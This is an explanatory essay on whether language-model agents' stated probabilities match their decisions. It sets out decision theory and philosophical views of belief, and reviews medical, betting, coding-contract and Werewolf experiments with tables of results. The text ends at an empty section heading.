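# Do language-model agents act on the beliefs they state? Behavioural tests, and how well people report their own beliefs

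## What it means to say that a belief explains an action

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. If someone asks such an agent how likely it is that a patient has kidney disease, it will usually give a number, and it can also decide whether to order a test. Researchers in machine learning, economics and philosophy study whether the decision fits the number. This matters to users because they tend to take what an agent says it believes as a guide to what it will do. It also matters to people who check agents for deception, because nobody can show that an agent lied without some view of what it believed.

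### How an agent produces words and actions

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, called the prompt, cut into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers set the function's numbers, called weights, in training, first by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, then by adjusting it towards answers that human raters prefer. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back in. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the draw as a weighted lottery. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the likely draws are "David" and then "Fincher", but other names also have a small chance.

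Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ, and a small difference can grow because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. This matters most when the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer or action. One unlikely word near the start may lead the reasoning to a different conclusion. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to do, so researchers run the model many times on the same input and count how often a behaviour occurs, which is called resampling. This can't be done with human subjects, but it works with a model because, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each new conversation starts the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts.

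A developer turns a model into an agent by putting it in a loop. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals written in ordinary language. Some of the text the model writes is a command, for instance to search a database or order a laboratory test. Other software carries out the command and pastes the result into the next prompt. The same random sampling of text therefore produces both the agent's statements and its actions, and nothing in this process guarantees that they agree.

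### One action, many explanations

People usually explain an action by citing a belief and a preference. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and dislikes getting wet. Decision theory represents both with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the agent. In this theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For a yes-or-no decision, this rule reduces to one short formula.

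Take the choice whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, one of the settings in Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Let p be the probability of disease. Testing a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs one unit. Leaving a sick patient untested is a missed case and costs r units. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of testing is then (1 − p) × 1, and the expected cost of not testing is p × r. Testing is the better choice when pr > 1 − p, which rearranges to

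p > 1/(r + 1).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the agent should act. It is 50% if both errors are equally bad (r = 1), 33% at r = 2, 20% at r = 4 and 10% at r = 9. An experimenter can present the same threshold in different ways. Smolin and Wilder treat an instruction to act above 33%, an instruction to weigh missed cases twice as heavily as false alarms, and a bet at 2:1 odds as the same problem for an agent that maximises expected utility.

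Suppose that a model reads a patient's record and declines to order the test. Perhaps it puts the risk at 15% and counts a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, so the risk is below the threshold of 20%. Or perhaps it puts the risk at 30% and counts a missed case as only twice as bad, so the risk is below the threshold of 33%. The two explanations differ by a factor of two on both the danger and the stakes, but the refusal fits both. It also fits endlessly many others, since it shows only that p, the model's estimate of the risk, is no higher than 1/(r + 1), where r is how many times worse the model considers a missed case than a false alarm. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, argues more generally that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so the explanation is empty until something constrains them.

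One way to fix them is to specify the costs in the prompt. A model told that r = 4 should order the test if it puts the probability at 30% and decline if it puts it at 15%. If r is then raised step by step, a model that puts the probability at 15% should switch from declining to ordering between r = 5 (threshold 16.7%) and r = 6 (threshold 14.3%), which shows that its belief lies between those two thresholds. This works only if the model adopts the costs in the prompt. If training has made it cautious about medical matters whatever the stated costs, the switching point reflects that caution as well as the belief.

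Economists who study people avoid this problem by using money. They can offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Because the prize is the same either way, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. They can also pay her by the Brier score. If she announces probability x for an event, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars when it happens and 1 − x² dollars when it does not, so her expected payment is highest when x is her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that neither method carries over to language models. A model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

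A more ambitious approach infers belief and preference together from a large pattern of choices. Savage's theorem, which Wilder takes as a starting point, says that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function under some probability distribution. One can then call that distribution the agent's belief. The words "as if" matter because there are two traditional readings of a credence, which Keeling and Street distinguish. On one, a credence is a real mental state that, together with utilities, causes behaviour. On the other, common in microeconomics, it is a formal construct that an observer derives from choices, and it need not correspond to anything in the agent's head.

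### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an agent declined the test "because it thought the risk was low" may mean any of four things.

- The belief is consistent with the action: at that degree of belief, and with the costs the agent faces, the action is the best one available.
- The belief predicts the action: an observer who knows the belief can forecast what the agent will do in new cases better than one who does not.
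- The belief causes the action: if the belief were different and all else stayed the same, the agent would act differently.
- The agent can report the belief, or the part it played: its own account of what it believes or why it acted is true.

None of these guarantees the next. If an agent never orders tests, its refusals are consistent with its belief whenever the patient is at low risk, but the belief doesn't predict its actions, because it refuses at 5% and at 95% alike. If an experimenter tells another agent to use r = 4 and it orders tests only above 60%, its belief predicts its actions perfectly, but those actions are inconsistent with the belief between 20% and 60%. At 50%, refusing has an expected loss of 2 units and testing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the belief-action gap is 1.5 units, the extra loss from refusing given the agent's own belief.

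A belief can also predict an action without causing it. The word "diabetes" in a patient's record might raise the probability that a model states and, separately, make the model more likely to order a test. The stated probability would then predict the order, but changing it would not affect the order. Testing whether the belief causes the action requires intervening on the belief. An agent might also misreport its reasons, for example by citing hospital policy when it ordered a test because of its risk estimate. Psychologists use the term "confabulation" when people unknowingly make up false accounts of their own reasons.

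The evidence for these claims comes from different sources, and it helps to distinguish the three things they measure. A stated belief is what an agent says it takes to be true, often as a probability. A latent belief is a degree of belief that an observer infers from a pattern of answers and choices. A self-report is the agent's account of what it believes or why it acted.

### What it takes to have a belief at all

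Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief in a language model. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the right behaviour is enough. Smolin and Wilder quote a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beliefs that meet this test are real, whatever else is true of the machine. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that models sometimes coin names for new things, and that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the computation do. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism even some credence should become more confident that models have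 such states.

Wilder requires a system to meet some standard of rationality before it counts as having beliefs, because many predictable things, such as clocks, have none. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that next-word predictors are bound to have circular preferences and incoherent probabilities, so a bettor could sell them a set of bets that loses whatever happens. If he is right and belief requires perfect rationality, then models have no beliefs, but neither do people, whose judgements also break the probability axioms. Interpretationists therefore need a standard of "rational enough", and where to set it is partly a matter of judgement.

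A similar view treats belief like a personality trait. An extravert is someone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever sort of brain is responsible. Schwitzgebel applies this account to belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so he coins "belief\*" for the behavioural dispositions alone. Roughly, a model believes\* that P if it consistently affirms P when asked, relies on P when other answers depend on it, rarely contradicts it, and maintains it until contrary evidence turns up. In March 2025 he judged that models met this criterion for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but often failed elsewhere. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, and a few lines later gave cobalt.

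Schwitzgebel's account changes what some of the four claims mean. A glass breaks because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition, not a hidden part of the glass. In the same way, an agent might act "because" it believes something without a separate inner state causing the action. The account also applies to agents that say one thing and do another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) considers people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often behave otherwise, and concludes that it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they do not. By that reasoning, an agent that says a risk is 30% but acts as though it were 5% need not have a hidden real belief, and may be somewhere between believing and not believing what it says.

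Representationalists want more. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe their requirement as an information-carrying internal state that has content, can cause things, and plays the right role in the system. Herrmann and Levinstein spell out that role for language models in four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

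- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and it stays put when someone rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to decide what to output.

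No single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

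Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for the inside of a model, but behaviour can test a good part of them. Coherence is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can ask about P, not-P and P in other words, and compare the answers without knowing whether P is true. Accuracy can be tested wherever the facts are settled. For uniformity, behaviour can show that the same link between belief and decision holds for patients and for card games, but not that the model encodes truth in the same way throughout. Use is the hardest to test. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive, but the two goals lead to quite different behaviour, so the same choices can again fit many pairs of beliefs and preferences. Choices that shift with a belief are some evidence of use, but showing that a particular internal state is responsible requires altering that state and seeing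 whether the output changes.

Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can reveal about a model's beliefs. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did no long-term planning and only produced text. That reason is weaker now that agents act through tools, and Smolin and Wilder learn a good deal from text alone by asking for 16 different outputs on each case. Friedman and Duede raise the opposite worry, that probes cannot distinguish believing something from merely accepting it as a basis for action. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. In the kidney example, then, raising r should change the decision but not the stated probability. If the stated probability rises with r, it is behaving less like a belief.

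Some sceptics object to describing language models as having beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. The reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which he attributes to the thread of a conversation rather than to the model in the abstract. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation rather than a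 theory of belief. A sceptic can accept every behavioural result when it is described in terms of quasi-beliefs.

Keeling and Street raise a narrower doubt, which is more troublesome for anyone running experiments. They find it plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. But they think the usual measurements might miss those credences. Researchers ask the model for a percentage, count how often it gives the same answer over many runs, or read off the probability it assigns to the token "True". The three figures need not match. A model could even give well-calibrated percentages, so that things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, by imitating the way a well-calibrated person talks.

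## Testing a stated probability against the decisions that should follow from it

If a model's percentages only imitate the way well-calibrated people talk, they should have little to do with what the model does. An experimenter can check this by asking for a probability and a decision that ought to depend on it, then comparing the two. A mismatch may come from the experimenter's assumptions about how bad each outcome would be, rather than from the belief. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test that needs no such assumptions. Two other groups tested models with bets and with paid coding work, and their results conflict.

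### Asking for the number and the decision separately

The test uses cases whose outcomes the experimenters know but withhold from the model. Yamin and colleagues give the model a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, with an abnormal heart tracing, and ask for the probability that the patient has structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask whether the model can decide if the patient is likely to have the disease, and what it would decide if it had to. The answers amount to one of three actions: diagnosing the disease, ruling it out, or deferring.

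The model states its probability and chooses its action in separate conversations, because a model that has just written "70%" may choose whatever action looks consistent with that text. The data for each patient are a stated probability, an action and a true outcome.

The prompts do not specify how bad each kind of error is, so a single decision cannot show that a model acted against its belief. But some patterns across hundreds of decisions would make no sense no matter how bad each kind of error was, and those patterns can show it.

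### What a near-rational agent would do

An agent that always took the best action would do the same thing every time it held the same belief. Language models don't, if only because of random sampling. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard from economics, the perturbed utility maximiser. This agent chooses a probability for each action instead of a single action. It gains by putting more probability on actions with higher expected utility, but it also pays a penalty that depends on how it spreads its choices. If p is its belief that the patient is ill, it picks the probabilities q that maximise

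Σₐ qₐ × [p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, well)] − C(q).

Here qₐ is the probability of action a, u(a, ill) is the utility of that action when the patient is ill, and C is the penalty. The penalty must be convex, meaning that the penalty for a blend of two ways of choosing is never larger than the average of their separate penalties. The experimenter doesn't need to know u or C.

If a missed case in the kidney test example is four times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 20%. With no penalty, the agent never orders the test below 20% and always orders it above. With one common penalty (a quarter of the sum of q × ln q over the actions), it orders the test 12% of the time at a belief of 10%, 50% of the time at 20%, and 88% of the time at 30%. The agent still makes mistakes, but it makes worse mistakes less often.

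### Does the stated probability contain everything the decision used?

For an agent of this kind, the belief fixes the odds of each action. Two patients with the same p have the same chance of treatment, whichever of them turns out to be ill. An observer who already knows p should therefore learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the action. In symbols,

Pr(action | p, outcome) = Pr(action | p).

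Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients. It treats 100 of them, of whom 45 are ill, and leaves the other 100 untreated, of whom 15 are ill. In total, 60 of the 200 are ill, so the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated. An observer who forecasts 30% for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. If the observer also sees the actions, the best forecasts are 45% for the treated patients and 15% for the rest. The errors in the two groups are then 0.2475 and 0.1275, which average 0.1875. Knowing the actions reduces the error, so the treatment decisions must have drawn on information about the patients that the stated 30% left out.

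No choice of costs can explain the pattern, since any costs would give all 200 patients the same chance of treatment. An unusual attitude to risk can't explain it either, because Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents that follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people overweight losses and distort probabilities.

But a model can also fail for two less interesting reasons. First, its decisions may depend on something other than the illness. If it treats diabetic patients more readily at the same level of risk, and diabetic patients are ill more often than their stated risk implies, then its decisions will carry information about the outcome. Second, the stated number may be noisy. Among the patients given 30% on one run, some would get 20% on most runs and others 40%. If the decisions follow the usual figure, the treated patients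 will be ill more often than the untreated ones, even though the model has withheld nothing. This effect could be large, since repeated answers to the same prompt had a typical standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the data from Yamin and colleagues.

### Does the decision move with the belief?

The second condition concerns how choices change as the belief rises. When there are only two actions and a higher risk makes treatment more attractive, the share of patients treated should never fall as p rises.

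Deferral complicates this, because an agent might defer rarely at 5%, often at 40% and rarely again at 95%. The general condition uses dₐ = u(a, ill) − u(a, well), which is how much better action a turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. In a three-action version of the kidney problem, diagnosing the disease has d = 1, ruling it out has d = −4, and a deferral that is equally good whether the patient is ill or well has d = 0. As p rises, the average of d, weighted by the probability of each action, must not fall. The agent can then defer more and later less as p rises, but it can't shift from diagnosing the disease to ruling it out. Since the experimenter doesn't know the real values of d, the agent fails the test only if no set of values would fit its choices.

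Yamin and colleagues report results for a simpler version that compares two actions at a time. This version also assumes that offering the third action does not change the relative odds of the other two. They sort the cases into bins by stated probability and count how often the model prefers one action to the other in each bin. A violation is a pair of bins in which the preference moves the wrong way by more than chance would explain.

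### Results from four medical settings

Two of the settings use real records, one from more than 100,000 hospital encounters in which doctors had checked for structural heart disease, and the other from a large American telephone survey that asks about diabetes. The remaining two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, use probability models that a specialist in paediatric medicine built by hand. Yamin and colleagues drew 200 cases from each setting and ran every case five times. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning.

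To measure how badly a language model fails the first condition, they train a statistical model to predict its action from its stated probability, then see how much the predictions improve when the statistical model is also given the true outcome. In the example of 200 patients, the outcome would help because the language model treats 75% of the ill patients and only 39% of the healthy ones. The table shows the improvement as a percentage reduction in log loss, an error score that is higher when a forecast gives a lower probability to what happened. For a near-rational agent that reported its belief exactly, the improvement would be zero.

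| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

The improvement in prediction is reliably above zero in 12 of the 16 pairings. A separate significance test, based on the mutual information between action and outcome at a given stated probability, finds a violation in all 16. The two measures can give different pictures of a violation's size. Llama on colic has the largest violation by mutual information but one of the smallest improvements in the table. The improvement in prediction is probably the better guide, because it was measured on patients whose data were not used to fit the statistical model. By that measure, the stated probabilities often contain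 most of the information used in the decision, but this may not hold for a new model or a new disease.

Poor calibration does not explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues replaced each stated probability with a corrected one that matched the observed frequency of illness, keeping the probabilities in the same order, and still found the violations. This is expected, since the stated 30% in the worked example was already calibrated.

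They also checked whether the language models were responding to other features of the patient, by giving the statistical model the full description as well. The outcome usually helped less, but it still improved the predictions significantly in 12 of the 16 pairings. They conclude that the context cannot explain this inconsistency, which seems too strong. A language model sees only the description of the patient, so the outcome could not improve predictions made by someone who knew exactly how the model responds to each description. The remaining improvement more likely means that the statistical model had not fully learned those responses from 200 patients. The check also can't separate unusual preferences from unreported beliefs, because both depend on the description.

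The models satisfy the second condition much more consistently. In choices between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out, 15 of the 16 pairings show no significant violation. The exception is Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between bins go in the wrong direction. Most other violations involve deferral. For example, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning each violate the condition in 30% of the comparisons between deferring and ruling out a fever.

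The good result on diagnosis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt defines "Yes" as meaning that the patient is likely to have the disease. That is close to asking for the belief again, so the test partly compares one statement with another. The models do worse on deferring, which is more like a real action.

GPT-5 with high reasoning comes closest to the standard. It has no significant violations of the second condition, and its improvements in the table average about 5%, against about 12% for the same model with minimal reasoning. Its stated probabilities are also the most stable when the prompt changes. In one variation, Yamin and colleagues told the models that they would score each probability by its absolute distance from the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. The best response to that rule is to answer 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer to one's belief. The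 answers from GPT-5 with high reasoning typically moved by only about 6 points, compared with about 22 for Llama. GPT-5 was not adjusting its answers to improve its score, which is some evidence that they express a belief.

An agent can act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another. For example, a model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of its probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely it thinks the patient is to smoke. All the models broke this rule by wide margins, and those that did best on decisions were not the most consistent.

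### Bets that contradict stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found a much wider gap. They asked seven models how likely the event was in each of 366 open questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They then offered each model a bet at odds based on the site's forecasts and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

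A bettor's caution affects how much to stake on such a bet, but not which side to take. One of the questions was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market probability was 45.4%. An agent that believes 30% should bet on No, and one that believes 60% should bet on Yes. For an agent with logarithmic utility, which values each extra dollar less as it gets richer, the best stake on Yes is a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money, where p is the agent's probability and m is the market's. At p = 60%, that is about 27%.

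Each model bet on the side that its stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the wrong side in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because when Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at unfair odds, every model except Gemma 2 chose the right side each time, and GPT-4o also staked exactly the right amount.

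The bets weren't random either. Most stayed in the same direction when the utility function in the prompt changed, but they apparently didn't follow the probability that the model had given earlier. The wording of the betting prompt suggests that they followed a new estimate instead. The prompt includes the market odds, along with instructions to form an independent estimate of the true probability and compare the two. A model that said 30% before it saw the odds might move to 50% afterwards, and a bet on Yes would then fit its new belief, but Pal and colleagues scored that bet against the old one. Their sample prompt also includes a worked example in which the right bet is on Yes, which may have nudged models that way.

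Another of their experiments supports this reading. They asked factual, coding and mathematical questions, challenged each answer with a remark such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept it. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. Like the second condition of Yamin and colleagues, this prediction holds however willing the model is to give way in general. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence and persistence always rise together, GPT-4o scored 0.84, among the best results, even though it usually bet against its stated confidence. A general disconnect between its confidence and its behaviour is therefore unlikely, though results varied a good deal by model and subject. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, meaning it gave up its most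 confident answers most readily.

### Accepting work on the strength of one's own estimate

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied models' beliefs about themselves. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An agent that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever its estimate is above 50%.

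The models were overconfident. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could do only half of them, yet every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after experience with eight contracts. But the models decided consistently, given those estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold estimate that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and these thresholds correctly classified nearly all of the decisions. They conclude that the models decide roughly rationally and do badly because their estimates are too high.

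Part of that result comes from the method. A model that accepts 95 of 100 contracts fits some threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever its estimates are. The models also gave their estimate and then their decision in a single message, and a model that has just written "LIKELIHOOD OF SUCCESS: 90%" will rarely go on to write "NO". Yamin and colleagues avoided this arrangement.

Barkan and colleagues go on to work out each model's utilities from its thresholds. At the threshold t the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if w is its profit so far,

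t × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

If the threshold t is 60%, the next dollar is worth two-thirds as much to the model as the last one. In the paper's results, utility always rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so it is not evidence of rationality. The thresholds do show caution, since a threshold above 50% means that a model values a further dollar less than the one it already has. A simpler explanation for this caution is that the prompt told the models to decline any contract on which they were not confident of success.

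Claude 3.5 Sonnet became only slightly less confident over the nine contracts, but it went from accepting most of them to accepting about half, and its profits rose. Anyone who looked only at its stated estimates would have missed most of what it learned.

### Why the results differ

The distance between the statement and the decision helps reconcile the three sets of results. Barkan and colleagues asked for both in one message and found close agreement. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations with the same information and found moderate agreement. Pal and colleagues used separate prompts, added new information before the decision, and found the least agreement. In the last two studies, the model may simply have held different beliefs when it stated a probability and when it made a decision. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully while it reasons, so it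 can reach different views of the same patient in two conversations that begin with the same description.

Pal and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Smolin and Wilder report that the most capable models are much less likely to contradict themselves in this way, for example by calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet on it at 2:1. The high rates of contradictory bets therefore probably overstate how often current agents make them, though any model's beliefs can change between the question and the decision.

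### What passing the test can show

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's choices meet both conditions if and only if some near-rational agent with the model's stated beliefs would produce the same pattern of beliefs, actions and outcomes. For this result, the penalty can be any convex function, including one that allows ties between different ways of choosing.

This behavioural test is easy to pass. An agent that states a random probability for each patient and decides what to do by tossing a coin meets both conditions, because its actions carry no information about the outcome and it never becomes less likely to act as the stated probability rises. An agent that never treats anyone also passes. An agent whose preferences put its threshold for ordering medical tests at 20% could order them only above 60% and still pass. The behavioural test doesn't specify the agent's preferences, so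 it can't detect this kind of gap between belief and action.

A model could also pass the test without its belief causing its decision, since something else in the patient's description might produce both the stated probability and the decision. The test can show that a stated belief is consistent with what the model does, and the statistical comparison shows how well the belief predicts the decision. Showing that the belief caused the decision would require intervening on the belief.

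A model that fails the test may not believe the probability it stated, or it may believe it but not be even roughly rational. A researcher with a different standard of rationality could interpret the same failure differently.

Finally, testing the first condition requires cases with known outcomes. Medical records and coding tasks supply them, but questions about 2027 will not until the year is over. Many of the beliefs that matter in an agent's work, such as whether a user is telling the truth, may never have a recorded answer. The second condition can be tested without outcomes, but that test detects fewer violations. In the medical tests, all 16 pairings violated the first condition by the mutual-information test, while 8 showed no significant violation of the second.

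## Inferring one belief from many different questions

A model can give two different probabilities when asked the same question twice, so no single answer is a reliable measure of what it believes. Smolin and Wilder therefore treat each answer as a noisy sign of one underlying degree of belief. They ask a model many questions about the same case, infer the belief from some of the answers, and use it to predict the rest. Whether the predictions succeed shows whether the model behaves as though its answers come from a single belief about the case.

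### Sixteen questions about each case

The experiment uses 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a person's details from a large American health survey, such as age, body mass index and history of diabetes, and the unknown is whether that person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, the model reads part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf between leading language models. Most players in this party game try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, the model reads two versions of a social-science survey experiment and has to judge whether the average response was higher in version A than in version B.

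For every case, Smolin and Wilder use the same set of 16 prompts:

- Three ask how likely the event is: as a number between 0 and 1, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges.
- One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and leaves the standard to the model.
- Twelve ask for a decision by a given standard. Four state a probability threshold, four state how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and four offer a bet.

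The last twelve questions form four groups of three equivalents. Each group has one question that uses a cost ratio r of 2, 4, 9 or 19, one that uses the matching threshold of 33%, 20%, 10% or 5%, and one that offers a bet that wins r points or loses 1. Every prompt repeats the whole case and asks for reasoning before the answer.

The nine models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder keep only the cases in which their software could read all 16 of a model's answers. This excludes few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so that model's Werewolf results are less reliable.

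### Why the link between belief and answer has to be simple

The statistical model gives each case a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the latent belief. The probability that the language model states varies around z according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to the range from 0 to 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

The mean of this distribution is z, and a larger φ means that the stated probabilities cluster more tightly around it. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j,

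logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are fixed for each prompt across all 500 cases, so only z can account for differences between patients. The language model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, which gives its effective threshold on that prompt. The larger βⱼ is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes around that threshold. A similar formula covers the two questions with five possible answers.

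These restrictions matter because a single number can encode any set of answers if any decoding rule is allowed. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns. Someone could assign each pattern its own decimal between 0 and 1, then recover all 13 answers with a lookup table. The decimal would fit any behaviour, but a higher value would not mean that the event was more likely. The positive slope rules this out. If every decision switched sharply at its own threshold, the answers would change from no to yes one at a time as z rose, and only 14 of the 8,192 patterns could occur. Gradual switching allows the other patterns but makes most of them unlikely.

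The slope restriction is the two-action case of the second condition that Yamin, Tang and colleagues derived for near-rational agents. The statistical model also assumes that the answers are independent given z, so they can be related only through the belief.

### Working out a belief from two decisions

Suppose an observer knows two of a model's decisions about a patient. The model would screen her if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm (r = 9), but not if it were four times as bad (r = 4). To keep the arithmetic short, let z be 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, each equally likely at the start, and let the model respond to the stated ratio with a slope of β = 2. The odds that it screens are then (r × z/(1 − z))². To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the two decisions at each value of z, then rescales the results to sum to one.

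| Possible belief z | Chance of screening at r = 9 | Chance of not screening at r = 4 | Probability of this z, given both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 96% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% | 84% | 37% |
| 20% | 84% | 50% | 37% |
| 40% | 97% | 12% | 11% |

The average of z is now about 16%, so the observer predicts that the model would state a probability of about 16%. The observer also predicts that it would accept a bet at 19:1 about 84% of the time and a bet at 2:1 about 16% of the time. If the model instead stated 70%, accepted the bet at 2:1 and refused the one at 19:1, no value of z would fit well.

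Smolin and Wilder let z take any value between 0 and 1. They estimate its starting distribution and the settings for each prompt on 80% of the cases, using a fifth of those to decide when to stop fitting. They then make predictions on the remaining 20%.

### How well one number predicts the answers

They predict the 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and then the reports from the decisions. Their main measure is the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of differently answered cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose slowly and noisily with z, while the most capable models came closer to switching at a threshold.

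A harder test asks whether the observer can predict a kind of question that was absent from the fitting. Here Smolin and Wilder use one rule for all twelve decisions with a stated standard,

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fit the rule to two of the three framings and predict the third, or fit it to two domains and predict the third, or do both at once. An observer might then use what it learned from thresholds and costs for patients and Werewolf players to predict bets on survey experiments. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. The weaker models became considerably harder to predict.

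This is good evidence for a common source, but the questions are more alike than they might seem. A model told to screen above 20% will probably estimate the risk in its reasoning and then compare it with 20%, so predicting its decision from a stated probability partly means predicting one estimate from another. Only one of the 13 questions, the plain decision, shows what the model does with its belief when it isn't given a standard for deciding.

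Smolin and Wilder also measure how much an observer loses by relying on the stated number alone. They divide the concordance index's rise above 0.5 with that one answer by its rise with all the other answers. For example, if the full set gave 0.90 and the number alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The actual share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. Asking a capable model for a percentage therefore reveals most of what the other questions would about the order of the cases, from least to most likely. The index measures only that order, so it does not show whether the model acts at the right level of risk.

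### The same decision in different words

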